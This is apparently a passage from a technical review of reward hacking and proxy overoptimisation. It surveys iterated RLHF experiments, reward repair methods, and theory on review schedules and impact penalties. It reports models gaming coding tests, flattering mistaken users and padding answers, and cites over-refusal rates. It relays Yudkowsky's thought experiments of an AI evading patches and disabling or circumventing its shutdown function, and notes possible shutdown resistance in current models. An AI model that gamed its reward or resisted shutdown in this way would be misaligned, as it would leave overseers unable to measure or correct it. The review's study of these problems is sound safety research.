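- Every round compares the current policy with the reference policy, and with nothing else.
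- Each policy has a finite number of possible runs, and the person compares every run of one with every run of the other.
- All runs begin in the same situation, which a designer can arrange by adding an artificial first step.
- The corrected reward agrees with every preference collected so far.

Since the policy hasn't changed, the person has already compared its runs with those of the reference policy. The policy is optimal under the corrected reward, so none of its runs has more regret under that reward than any reference run. The corrected reward agrees with the person's answers, and the person is never wrong, so the same holds under the true reward. The policy's average result must therefore be at least as good as the reference policy's.

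The theorem doesn't show that the policy will ever stop changing. The experiments also break the second assumption, because the simulated answers contained errors and depended on total reward instead of regret. The good results therefore suggest that PBRR can work outside the theorem's conditions, but they don't test the theorem.

Even when every assumption holds, a weak reference policy makes the guarantee weak. A made-up choice among four options, similar to an example in the paper, shows how the loop can stop too early.

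| Option | True value | Proxy at first | Proxy after one correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | below 4 |
| B (reference) | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 9 | 2 | 2 |

In the first round, the optimiser chooses A, the person prefers B, and the correction lowers the proxy's value for A. In the second round, the optimiser chooses C. The person prefers C to B, and the proxy already ranks them that way, so nothing changes. The loop settles on C, which beats the reference as the theorem guarantees, and never tries D. If D's true value were 1, the same procedure would have found the best option after one correction.

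A variant of PBRR addresses this by sometimes comparing other policies, choosing those that the answers so far leave most in doubt. It has a stronger guarantee, but only when the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. The researchers considered this variant impractical for their benchmark and didn't use it there.

### Faults that inspection misses

Some faults appear only after the scoring function stops measuring. Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to try to design a circuit that would produce a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second. The scoring function sampled the output for two thousandths of a second, and one circuit earned a nearly perfect score. An oscilloscope then showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was working as a radio receiver, amplifying signals from nearby computers that happened to be steady enough during the sample.

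Further training can also expose a fault in a repaired reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on rewards that PBRR had repaired. In the glucose simulation, these policies did well at the usual length of training, but their true performance eventually declined when training continued much longer. The researchers recommend training only as long as during the repair, which stops training before it exposes a fault that the inspections never reached.

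Other faults appear only in rare situations. Difficult situations, such as busy traffic or bad weather, aren't always the most informative places to look for them. He and Dragan simulated a designer whose true weights they knew and compared ways of choosing the next traffic situation for her to examine. Their method led to better rewards than choosing at random or choosing the situations that seemed hardest. One useful situation was a road with only two other cars, where the self-driving car crashed.

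A fault may also have several possible causes. OpenAI trained an agent to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools, but one version couldn't learn even the steps needed to make a pickaxe. It might have explored too little, or the rewards might have been too rare. The researchers' main hypothesis was a glitch that let the agent make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it. The reward function counted the item, but the agent couldn't use it. The reward for a crafting table would therefore have looked normal, and the problem would have appeared only when the agent needed a real table to make the pickaxe.

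Preferences leave a similar ambiguity because they show which run is better but not why. In the tomato task, one of the competing methods learned a reward from scratch. After 1,800 preferences, its data included many pairs in which the better run visited more tomatoes. That pattern fits the correct reward, which is for watering each tomato once, but it also fits a reward for every moment spent on a tomato square. The method learned the second reward, and the robot stayed on a single tomato. Comparing a run that stays on one tomato with a run that visits several would distinguish the two rewards, but designers may not have a run of the first kind until a faulty reward produces one.

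## Does retraining a reward model in rounds remove the error?

Learned reward models for chatbots have the same problem as the tomato robot's reward, because the answers that would expose an error may not exist until someone trains a policy on the faulty model. People have judged only the starting policy's answers, and training soon moves the policy towards high-scoring answers that differ from them. *CoRe* (2026), a paper on video generators, argues that the main problem is a lack of supervision on the new outputs that optimisation creates, rather than an inaccurate reward model.

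In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to act as a clinical counsellor, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. At first almost none of its replies began with "Okay", but by the end of training about 60% did. When they trained a model to write short stories, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

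The usual remedy, *iterated RLHF*, is to retrain the reward model on judgements of the current policy's answers and then train the policy again. Raters now see many answers that begin with "Okay" and can mark them down, at least when the other answer in the pair begins differently.

### Four rounds with a simulated judge

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this remedy over four rounds. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a gold model in place of people. It had 7 billion parameters, while the policy had 410 million and most of the proxy reward models had 70 million. The prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions for testing chatbot training methods.

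In each round, the current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model supplied the preferences. Wolf and colleagues trained a new proxy on those preferences and optimised the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They kept the KL penalty so weak that a KL divergence of 200 lowered the policy's average reward by only 0.02. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy on 2,000 instructions it hadn't trained on. They ran most versions with eight random seeds and one version with four.

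In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that divergence for every method of choosing the preference data, as long as the policy was restarted from its original state each round. When all past data was pooled, the gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round. For most methods, the gains levelled off after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

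Average scores can hide differences in how the highest-scoring answers are rated, so Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores. In every round, the distributions drifted apart again at high KL divergence, and they did so fastest in the first round. This is probably because each new reward model is trained on answers the previous policy wrote. The next policy writes similar answers at first, then moves on to different ones, for which the reward model again has no judgements to rely on.

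### What to carry over between rounds

A developer starting a new round can reuse or discard the preferences, reward models and policies from earlier rounds. Wolf and colleagues compared several ways of handling each.

| What carries over | Options tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; all rounds pooled | Pooling was best |
| Reward models | Latest only; mean or lowest score from all models; one model with averaged parameters | Little difference with small models |
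| Starting policy | Original policy; last round's policy; a blend of the last round's starting and trained policies | The original policy was most robust |

Pooling was already ahead by the second round, and its advantage was clearest at KL divergences between 50 and 200. But by the fourth round the pooled data covered 4,000 comparisons, while the other two options still used 1,000. The reward models trained only on the latest data are a cleaner test of fresh judgements because they had no more data than in the first round. With these models, the policy no longer collapsed. Pooling's further lead may come mostly from the extra data, and the experiment did not include a version with 4,000 judgements collected at the start.

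Combining reward models gave no clear improvement over using only the latest one. But with larger proxies of 160 million parameters, taking the mean or the lowest of their scores worked much better, and by the fourth round both methods came close to the results of pooling.

The choice of starting policy mattered most. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the last round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. When they started afresh each round, performance improved every time. They attribute the failure partly to the policy's answers becoming less varied, which leaves later training with fewer alternatives to reinforce.

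The blended start was a compromise, with parameters set to

> (1 − η) × last round's starting policy + η × last round's trained policy

where η lies between 0 and 1. It improved steadily on average but couldn't rescue the runs that had suffered the worst damage. Restarting from the original policy avoids that damage, but it also discards any useful skills learned in earlier rounds, except where the preference data preserves them.

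Wolf and colleagues note that retraining in rounds isn't guaranteed to settle on a stable reward model. A reward model is stable if optimising a policy against it and then retraining it on that policy's answers produces the same reward model. By a known theorem, the rounds converge steadily to such a model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the answers. Reinforcement learning generally doesn't meet that condition, because a slight change in the reward can lead to a very different policy.

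The experiment also makes revision easier than it would be with human judges. The gold model's scores are correct by definition, and its way of scoring never changes. The policy stays the same size throughout, so the gold model never has to score work from a more capable system. The results therefore show only that a small reward model can move closer to a fixed larger one.

### Is it the rounds or the extra data?

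*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared schedules using the same number of judgements for each. The policy had 9 billion parameters, and the simulated judge was based on Google's larger Gemini 1.5 Pro model. The judge chose at random, with better odds for the answer it scored higher, so it sometimes picked the worse one.

One schedule collected every judgement on the original policy's answers before training. Another paused after every 25,600 judgements, pooled all the judgements so far, and retrained both the reward model and the policy from their starting points. A third updated both after every 64 judgements without restarting either. The two schedules that used fresh answers from the updated policy did much better than the first for the same number of judgements, so more data can't be the whole explanation.

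A more elaborate version of the continuous schedule sent the judge the pairs whose outcome the reward model predicted with the least certainty. With fewer than 20,000 judgements, it matched what the first schedule achieved with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold saving at a million judgements, but the projection extends a fitted curve well beyond their data.

The continuous schedule succeeded without restarting the policy, which seems to conflict with Wolf and colleagues' result. Frequent updates may help because they give the policy little time to move beyond what the reward model has learned. The training algorithm also mattered. Performance under earlier continuous methods collapsed after a while, and Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number to every training signal. As in the four-round experiment, the same simulated judge supplied both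 the training judgements and the final scores, which weakens both sets of results.

### Retraining on known exploits

Developers can also search for a reward model's weaknesses and retrain it on what they find. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), Beigi, Jin and colleagues trained a separate policy to earn high rewards while evading an exploit detector. They then retrained the reward model on that policy's answers and ran RLHF again. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

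| Fault | Before RLHF | After RLHF, original reward model | After RLHF, retrained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with users who are wrong | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% |
| Gaming the tests in coding tasks | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% |
| Average answer length, in tokens (word pieces) | 142 | 341 | 184 |

Retraining undid about three-quarters of the increase in agreement with mistaken users, four-fifths of the increase in length and just under half of the increase in test gaming. The pattern was similar for two other models. With retraining, Llama-3.1-8B's helpfulness score in the first test was 70.4 instead of 79.2, though its success rate on coding tasks barely changed. This was only one round of retraining, on exploits that another policy had been trained to find.

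Baldo and colleagues repaired a reward model for counselling and trained a new policy against it. The original model had learned from about 30,000 comparisons. To repair it, they added about 15,000 pairs that contrasted a reply showing a known exploit with one that showed none. The new policy's score on MindEval, a benchmark of mental health support conversations, rose at first and then fell while the reward kept rising. Most of the exploits they found this time were different from the earlier ones.

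The two reward models were almost equally accurate on test comparisons, at 78.5% and 78.6%, so a developer could not have told from that test that the retrained model had lost some weaknesses and still had others. However, nobody made new judgements for the added pairs. The preferred replies had to score in roughly the top quarter under the original reward model, so its other mistakes could have carried over. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against relying on a repair for known faults, but weaker evidence against collecting new human judgements.

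Showing the reward model more of each conversation didn't solve the problem either. One reply that begins with "Okay" is harmless, but a reward model that scores each reply in isolation can't detect that most of them begin that way. Baldo and colleagues therefore let the policy write up to four replies in conversation with a simulated patient. The reward model scored each reply using the conversation up to that point, but the benchmark score again rose and fell.

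### Updating the evaluator during training

Waiting until the end of a round gives the policy time to settle on an exploit. Baldo and colleagues tried adding penalties while training was still under way. Every five steps, a language model read 32 recent replies with their scores and could propose one new penalty for a suspicious pattern. A second language model checked every reply against the current list, and the policy trained on

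> reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

A penalty left the list when none of the sampled replies triggered it any more.

| Task | Training reward | Best benchmark score | Average in the last quarter of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling | With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Stories | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 |
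| Stories | With evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 |

The penalties raised the best score and prevented most of the later decline. They did better than stopping the original training at its best point, which a developer couldn't have found without the benchmark. In the counselling task, the language model identified 20 faults. Without penalties, over 90% of replies at the end of training showed at least one of these faults, and the average reply showed more than four, compared with fewer than two with penalties. The method can penalise a fault only after it appears in the replies, and only if the language model detects it.

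Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, updated the reward model at every training step without new human judgements. They gave it access to the policy's internal activations, which change during training. At each step, they took the highest- and lowest-reward answers to each prompt and trained a small part of the reward model to rank the higher one above the lower. The method raised the policy's win rate by 5.2% to 8.0% on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark, and by 6.3% on a summarisation task.

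These gains are useful, but the updates contain no new information about what people want. If the highest-scoring answer is an exploit, the update teaches the reward model to prefer it more strongly. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that an evaluator and a policy that adapt to each other can end up with the same blind spots. An update that takes its labels from the evaluator's own scores has no obvious way to prevent this.

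### Removing exploited features from a learned reward

When developers retrain a reward model, they can't easily see which errors have gone. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, tried to identify the exploited parts of a reward and remove them directly. Their method doesn't need the original reward model. It compares a language model's answers before and after RLHF, and trains a new network to recognise which answers came from the trained version. For each prompt, the network estimates

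> reward = log(probability after training ÷ probability before) + a constant

An answer that training made much more likely therefore receives a high reconstructed reward. Across five known reward models, the rank correlation between the reconstructed reward and the real one ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement.

A second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, splits the reconstructed reward into contributions from many features, only a few of which are active in any one answer. The researchers supply some known examples of reward hacking and flag a feature if it raises the reward there and

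> (average contribution in hacked answers − usual average) ÷ usual standard deviation > 2

For a model that wrote overlong answers, this method flagged 22 features, which covered habits such as restating the same point and adding needless caveats. The researchers then trained the policy further on a reward that kept the other features and subtracted the flagged ones.

In one test, the policy trained on the faulty proxy had a gold score of 3.52 and a proxy score 1.86 higher. After the repair, its gold score was 4.38 and the gap was 0.41. The proxy score therefore fell from 5.38 to 4.79 while the gold score rose, as one would expect if the policy had given up some of its exploits. In a separate test, an overly cautious model refused 23.4% of harmless requests before the repair and 8.2% after it. Its refusal rate for harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%.

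The repair started from the policy that had learned the exploits, so such damage isn't always permanent. The policies that failed to recover in Wolf and colleagues' experiment were much smaller and may have moved further from their starting point.

The abstract of *IR3* reports more than 90% precision in identifying the features responsible for hacking. The published results for detecting hacked answers with the flagged features are somewhat weaker, with an area under the precision–recall curve (a summary of precision across thresholds) between 0.78 and 0.84.

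The method also needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of the fault it is meant to remove, so someone must already know what the fault looks like. Beigi and colleagues tested a single repair and didn't reconstruct the reward again to check whether the policy had found new features to exploit.

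## Under what conditions is repeated correction sure to work?

The retraining experiments usually produced a better policy, but they did not guarantee one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, a designer who keeps revising her proxy will raise the true objective from one review to the next. The optimiser must not waste resources, and the designer must review often enough for the speed of the optimiser and know which attributes matter most at the time. The proofs also assume compactness, constant or diminishing returns on the attributes, and constant or rising costs.

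### Why reviews are not enough

The designer in this model can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the system off, but only at fixed intervals. At each review she can see every attribute, including those the proxy omits.

Proposition 3 shows that reviews alone do not guarantee a gain. Suppose the system raises revenue, the proxy, at a rate of ε while lowering well-being at a rate of 1/ε. If ε is 0.01 a day, revenue rises by a hundredth of a point each day while well-being falls by a hundred points. The system is still following its instructions, because the proxy is rising. More frequent reviews don't help, because for any interval between reviews, there is an ε small enough that the system does harm before the next one. A designer who judges each plan by its worst possible result should therefore switch the system off at once, which gives a gain of zero.

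Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result "unsatisfying and unsurprising", and few real systems would behave so badly. But it shows that, however careful the designer is, any guarantee must depend partly on how the optimiser behaves.

They therefore assume that the optimiser is *efficient*. It may move to a new state only if no other feasible state would give at least the same proxy score while changing some attribute less and no attribute more. In the recommendation example, the platform starts at (3, 3, 6, 6) with 10 units of spare resources, just enough to raise revenue and engagement quality to 3.74 each. A system that reached 3.74 on both and also cut diversity to 5 would be inefficient, because it could have left diversity alone. Once the spare resources run out, an efficient system may cut diversity only as much as the gains in revenue and engagement quality require.

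This is a substantial assumption. A proxy that omits diversity doesn't reward the system for preserving it, so the efficiency must come from something else, such as the optimiser's design.

### A proxy that works nearby

With an efficient optimiser, the designer can choose a proxy that is safe for small changes. Theorem 3 tells her to include the *J* attributes with the highest sensitivity in the present state. She scores them with the true objective's own formula, holding the omitted attributes at their present values:

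> proxy = *U*(included attributes, present values of omitted attributes)

The theorem applies when every attribute included in the proxy is strictly more sensitive than every omitted one. Any efficient change that raises such a proxy also raises the true objective, within some neighbourhood of the present state.

The recommendation example shows why it works. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell don't give figures for this part, so the ones here are calculated from the starting values supposed earlier. Revenue (*A*) and engagement quality (*B*) start with a sensitivity of 0.167, twice that of diversity (*C*) and well-being (*D*), so the right proxy is *A* + *B*. An efficient system puts everything it takes from *C* and *D* into *A* and *B*. As long as the sensitivities of *A* and *B* stay above 0.15 and those of *C* and *D* stay below 0.10, each unit of resource it moves adds at least 0.15 to the true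 objective and removes at most 0.10.

The guarantee is local because the sensitivities change as the system moves. *A* + *B* remains the right proxy until every attribute reaches 5, where all four sensitivities are equal.

The guarantee can also end before the true objective reaches its maximum. Suppose the designer can include only one attribute, and the platform is at (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6), where the true objective is 19.5. *A* and *B* tie for the highest sensitivity, so neither is strictly the highest. If she chooses *A* anyway, the system could raise it to 4 by cutting *B* to 3.46, which slightly lowers the true objective. In general, the guarantee ends when the *J* + 1 most sensitive attributes are tied.

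### How often to review

Proposition 4 turns the local guarantee into a limit on the time between reviews. Each interval yields an improvement if

> maximum speed × time between reviews ≤ distance to the edge of the safe neighbourhood

A system that changes the world twice as fast needs reviews twice as often.

Suppose the recommendation system raises *A* and *B* by half a point each per week, using the spare resources first and then taking equally from *C* and *D*. The designer switches it off at the first review where *A* and *B* have reached at least 5.

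| Weeks between reviews | *A* and *B* at each review | True objective at switch-off |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4, then 5 | 20 |
| 3 | 4.5, then 6 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 19.9 |
| 8 | 7 | 16 |

An overshoot of 1 reduces the gain by half a point, leaving three-quarters of what was possible, and an overshoot of 1.68 leaves none. Five-week reviews do better than three-week reviews because a five-week review happens to fall soon after the peak, which a designer can't plan for without knowing where the peak is.

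In the three-week case, the designer should have stopped at the first review or scheduled the next one sooner. She kept the proxy because *A* and *B*, both at 4.5, were still the most sensitive attributes. The true objective was already 19.9, though, and the system could raise *A* and *B* by only another 0.95 before the true objective fell below that value. Over the next three weeks, they rose by 1.5.

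The safe distance shrinks as the platform improves. Along this path, it is 2.26 when *A* and *B* are at 3.74, 0.95 when they are at 4.5, and 0.2 when they are at 4.9. A schedule that was safe at the beginning therefore becomes unsafe near the peak, unless the designer reviews more often, slows the system down or settles for slightly less than the best.

In the model, she can reverse an overshoot. At (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74), diversity and well-being are the most sensitive attributes, so she can put them in the proxy, and an efficient system will move resources back to them. Real damage may be harder to undo. If a platform's best contributors have left, changing the ranking may not bring them back.

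### Keeping everything else the same

Another remedy is to stop the system from changing the omitted attributes, an approach called *impact minimisation*. Proposition 2 shows that this removes overoptimisation. If the omitted attributes stay at their present values, the proxy in Theorem 3 equals the true objective, so raising the proxy can't lower the true objective.

In the recommendation example, holding diversity and well-being at 6 leaves enough resources to raise *A* and *B* to 3.74 each. The true objective reaches 19.5 and stays there without any review. It can't reach 20 because that would require giving up some diversity and well-being. If the platform had started with no spare resources, the system could only have traded revenue against engagement quality, which were already in balance.

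The difficulty is in telling the system what to hold constant. A designer can't write "keep community well-being at 6" if she has no measure of well-being, and she can't name an attribute that she has never considered. Researchers have therefore tried to penalise change in general. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, review methods of the form

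> reward = specified reward − λ × (distance between the present state and a baseline state)

The idea has some appeal because people have already arranged much of their surroundings to suit themselves, so most large changes are probably unwelcome. But the designer has to choose the baseline, the measure of distance and the weight λ, and can get any of them wrong.

The usual baseline is the state that would have resulted if the system had done nothing. For a self-driving car on a motorway, doing nothing means a crash. The baseline can also lead a system to undo its own work. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, a robot gets a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Without the robot the vase would have broken, so the robot puts it back on the belt after collecting the reward. Measuring from the previous moment instead of from the start removes this incentive,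 but it also removes the incentive for useful tidying up. A robot that opens the front door to go shopping, letting in a draught that will knock over a vase, then receives the same penalty whether or not it closes the door behind it.

A measure of distance has to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. Lindner and colleagues imagine a system that runs a chemical plant and pays a penalty for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a greater weight of harmless oxygen. Changing λ doesn't solve this, because the system shuts the plant down if λ is high and produces the toxic waste if λ is low. Some methods instead measure how much an action changes the system's ability to achieve various other goals. These can distinguish good changes from bad only if the designer chooses goals that reflect what people value, so she again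 has to specify an objective that may leave something out.

Designers often set λ by starting high and lowering it until the system does something useful. The range of suitable values may be narrow, so a single reduction can turn a system that does nothing into one that does harm. The problem is worse where small actions have large and unpredictable effects. Moving around changes the details of next month's weather, and a system that predicts consequences accurately will find such differences whatever it does. If the penalty covers all of them, the system will do nothing.

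According to *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), these measures work only in fairly simple environments such as grid worlds, because they require the system to observe the state of its surroundings. An agent on the open internet can't observe everything it might disturb.

Impact penalties may still be useful when a designer revises the objective in rounds. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the system ask the designer for feedback when the penalty is high, instead of weighing the penalty against the task. They also cite work in which the system asks a person which features of its surroundings it may change. Both ideas direct the designer's attention to changes she might otherwise miss, though she still has to judge whether they matter.

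### Reaching the best state

Proposition 5 shows that frequent review and impact minimisation can together reach the best attainable state, though neither is sure to do so alone. At each review, the designer puts only the most sensitive and the least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the system holds all the others constant. The proxy has to include the least sensitive attribute because it is the one she is willing to reduce, and the system can take resources only from attributes in the proxy.

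Suppose she lets each exchange finish before the next review. Where attributes tie, she can pick either.

| Round | Proxy | Resulting state (*A*, *B*, *C*, *D*) | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | (3, 3, 6, 6) | 18 |
| 1 | *A* + *D* | (5.24, 3, 6, 5.24) | 19.49 |
| 2 | *B* + *C* | (5.24, 4.74, 4.74, 5.24) | 19.97 |
| 3 | *A* + *B* | (5, 5, 4.74, 5.24) | 19.99 |
| 4 | *C* + *D* | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

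Each proxy in the table covers at most half of what she cares about, but the sequence still reaches the optimum. When she left *A* + *B* running with nothing held constant, the true objective ended at 14.1.

The general argument is similar. If two attributes differ in sensitivity, trading some of one for the other can raise the true objective, so improvement can stop only when all the sensitivities are equal and no resources are left over. Given diminishing returns and rising costs, no attainable state is better than that one. The process can't overshoot, because the proxy and the true objective rise and fall together while everything else stays the same. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this result has the requirements of both methods, and that each method is hard to put into practice even on its own.

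### What the designer has to measure

Neth accepts that changing a proxy over time can sometimes prevent its failure, but objects that this scheme requires measurements designers lack. Any attribute might become the most or least sensitive, and finding its sensitivity means measuring the true objective. If designers could make all those measurements, he argues, it isn't clear why they would need proxies.

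Repeated correction can fail if the designer is unable to measure even one attribute. Suppose the designer of the recommendation system can measure everything except well-being, and an efficient system takes all the resources it needs from well-being. At every review, revenue and engagement quality are lower than diversity, so they appear to be the most sensitive attributes and she keeps them in the proxy. When revenue and engagement quality reach 5.66, well-being is at zero and the true objective is 17.3, below where it started, even though she followed the rule correctly on the information she had.

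The objection is weaker when an attribute is expensive but possible to measure. A platform might pay for a thorough study of well-being every three months, even though it couldn't give its software a well-being score for each video. Neth points out that paying to pursue the true objective makes sense if the cost is no greater than the loss from using the proxy. Running *A* + *B* to the end falls 5.9 points short of the best state, so measurements that let the designer reach that state would be worth up to 5.9 points to her.

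Neth also objects that Proposition 5 relies on compactness, which excludes any true objective with a lower bound. This objection seems less serious, because passing the recommendation system's true objective through his sigmoid function would violate compactness but leave every state in the table above unchanged.

A designer who can't measure the true objective might review the system with the best test she has. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that a system can pass such a test in every round and still get worse in every round. In the paper's model, an automatic check accepts each update that raises a program's score on a set of timed tasks. A program might start out able to solve all ten tasks, but too slowly to finish any in time, so it scores 0. Each update makes it fast enough on one task but unable to solve another. After five updates, its score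 has risen to 5, but it can solve only five of the ten tasks.

Moser and colleagues constructed this sequence to prove that it can happen, but their proof doesn't show how often it would. A longer time limit would reveal the loss immediately, so they recommend occasionally repeating the test with a much longer limit. They leave open how fast hidden losses could grow if the system adapted to the schedule of longer tests. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's scheme, the gains do add up from round to round because each round raises the true objective, not just a test score.

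### Stopping when things get worse

Neth proposes a rule that requires less knowledge. The designer builds the best proxy she can and starts optimising it. If the true objective begins to fall, she stops, tries to build a better proxy and starts again. She only has to be able to tell whether things are getting better or worse overall, without measuring individual attributes or their sensitivities.

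The rule guarantees correspondingly less. It may never reach the best state, and a badly chosen proxy can lower the true objective from the first step, so the designer may end up slightly worse off. It does prevent a long decline. Neth compares it to the early stopping of Karwowski and colleagues, but his rule requires someone to notice the decline rather than a limit on how far the proxy can differ from the true reward.

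That can be hard, particularly if the effects take time to appear. Suppose the recommendation system again raises *A* and *B* by half a point a week, and the designer watches it constantly, but her information about the true objective is four weeks old. She learns that the peak has passed when *A* and *B* are already at 7 and the true objective is 16. A delay of about three and a half weeks is enough to cancel the whole gain. Reviewing more often wouldn't help, because she would still see the platform as it was four weeks earlier. She would have to slow the system down or find an earlier sign of trouble.

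Even if she notices a decline promptly, the optimiser may not have caused it. Neth mentions natural disasters and hostile agents, either of which could make things worse while the optimiser was helping. If she stopped it then, she would lose that benefit. Good luck could also hide real damage, so she might leave a harmful optimiser running. A website can separate the causes to some extent by keeping the old ranking for a random group of users and comparing them with the rest. A central bank can't do this because it has only one economy.

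Neth's rule and the scheme with regular reviews also both depend on someone being able to stop the optimiser, since spotting a decline early doesn't help if the system carries on. In public policy, he notes, laws or institutions may keep an optimiser going after people have seen that the proxy is failing. An AI system might resist being switched off. He cites some evidence of this in current language models, though it is unclear how much of that behaviour is role-play. He thinks making a system accept being switched off is arguably more tractable than finding the best proxy for every state.

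## Why does closing one loophole often open another?

Even if a designer can stop the optimiser whenever she likes, notices every fault promptly and adds a penalty for each one, the next version may still do something almost as bad for almost the same reason. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital. If an option *X* scored highest under the old objective, options that resemble *X* probably scored well too. When the designer penalises *X*, the optimiser can choose the most similar option that the penalty misses.

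A proxy for human happiness might give 100 points for administering heroin, 98 for cocaine and 5 for telling a good joke. If heroin's score is reduced by 100, the optimiser chooses cocaine. A penalty of 1,000 would have the same result, because the remaining error is in cocaine's score, which the penalty doesn't change.

### Happiness and drugs

Yudkowsky's main example is a thought experiment in which programmers build an AI system to maximise human happiness, which they define in terms of brain states. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. When the programmers give it more computing power, it starts planning to give people heroin. They penalise that, and it switches to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the official list of prohibited substances, and it considers inventing a new one.

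The programmers then write a broader penalty against forcibly drugging people. The system plans to build a separate machine to drug them, then to pay humans to do it, and then to run an advertising campaign so that people take heroin voluntarily. After a penalty for persuading people to use drugs, it goes back to taking out the rubbish, and the problem seems solved. Later the system becomes so capable that nobody can edit it against its will, and it then finds that it could alter people's brains to produce extreme levels of their own natural opiates.

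The programmers in the example discover each plan before the system carries it out, so faster inspection wouldn't help. Until the last step, the system also neither deceives them nor prevents their edits. Each patch stops the behaviour it describes, but the system still has the same reason to look for something similar. Because the example is a thought experiment, it can't show how often real systems behave like this.

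### When patching can finish

Yudkowsky expects closing one loophole to open another when three conditions hold. First, the system searches for whatever serves its goal, so it will still favor other routes to that goal after one is blocked. Second, it has too many options for the designer to check every one that resembles a forbidden option. Third, the designer can't specify exactly what she values in that setting.

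Noughts and crosses doesn't meet the second condition. If a designer penalises a program for playing in the centre, she can check the other eight squares and confirm that none of them works almost like the centre but falls outside her definition. More generally, suppose a short, fixed list of options includes *N* harmful ones that score higher than the best acceptable one, and each patch blocks one of them without changing the other scores. Patching is slow, but after *N* patches the optimiser chooses the acceptable option.

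Chess has too many positions to list, but it fails the third condition because the rules define checkmate exactly. A designer can reward winning and doesn't need to correct how the program evaluates positions one by one. Yudkowsky contrasts this with an imaginary early chess program that, for some strange reason, keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board. If the designer forbids that move, the program might start moving its queen to the left edge.

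In the drugs example, nobody knows *N*, and it rises whenever the system becomes able to do something new.

### Patch resistance

In Arbital's *Patch resistance*, Yudkowsky calls a problem *patch-resistant* if most simple fixes would only make it reappear elsewhere. The term is a warning against naive solutions, but a patch-resistant problem may still have a good solution. He gives two main sources of patch resistance.

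One reason is the *complexity of value*, the thesis that what people care about has no short description. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the molecules it covers form a very complicated set. "Don't do anything of low value" also sounds simple, but a system could follow it only if it already had the designer's whole idea of value. Without that, each patch settles one aspect and leaves the others open. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, programmers exclude artificial drugs and genetic changes, and then insist that happiness must come from events that naturally cause it. The system proposes to put everyone in a simulated world full of such events, since nothing in the earlier patches implied that the events had to be real.

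He contrasts this with mathematics, where skills tend to develop together. A system that could prove several of the hardest known theorems unaided could probably prove others too, without anyone programming each ability separately. If human values had a similar core, a few corrections might be enough to convey the rest.

AI researchers faced a partly similar problem when they tried to express everyday reasoning in formal logic. For example, a burglar alarm suggests a burglar, and an earthquake can set off the alarm, but an alarm during an earthquake probably doesn't mean a burglar. Researchers had to keep adding special cases until causal models, which represent what causes what, captured the whole pattern compactly. Yudkowsky tells this story as a warning about patching, but it also shows that patching can end once somebody finds the right structure. On his view of human values, designers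 can't count on finding a simple structure for them.

The other source of patch resistance is a goal that gives a system a reason to work around the restriction. A system can pursue almost any goal better if it keeps running, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off. Suppose programmers write a shutdown function and the system deletes it. They penalise deleting or blocking the function, so the system writes another function that restarts it after a shutdown. They penalise operating after a shutdown, so the system builds a second program to carry on its work while it is technically off. A shutdown is much easier to describe than happiness, but the patches still fail because each workaround helps the system achieve its goal.

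### Why growth matters

A designer tests a patch against the options the system has at the time. In the drugs example, the ban on persuasion appeared to work because the system couldn't yet alter brains directly. Yudkowsky therefore expects that a system that needed patch after patch at one level of capability will probably fail badly at a much higher one. He worries most about developers under pressure to get today's system working, since they have a strong incentive to accept a patch that removes the visible fault.

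This is a prediction about very capable systems, and it doesn't specify how fast harmful options become available. Greater ability could also help, because a system may get better at working out what a patch was for. Whether ability grows faster than people can correct the objective is a separate question.

### Patching simulated laws

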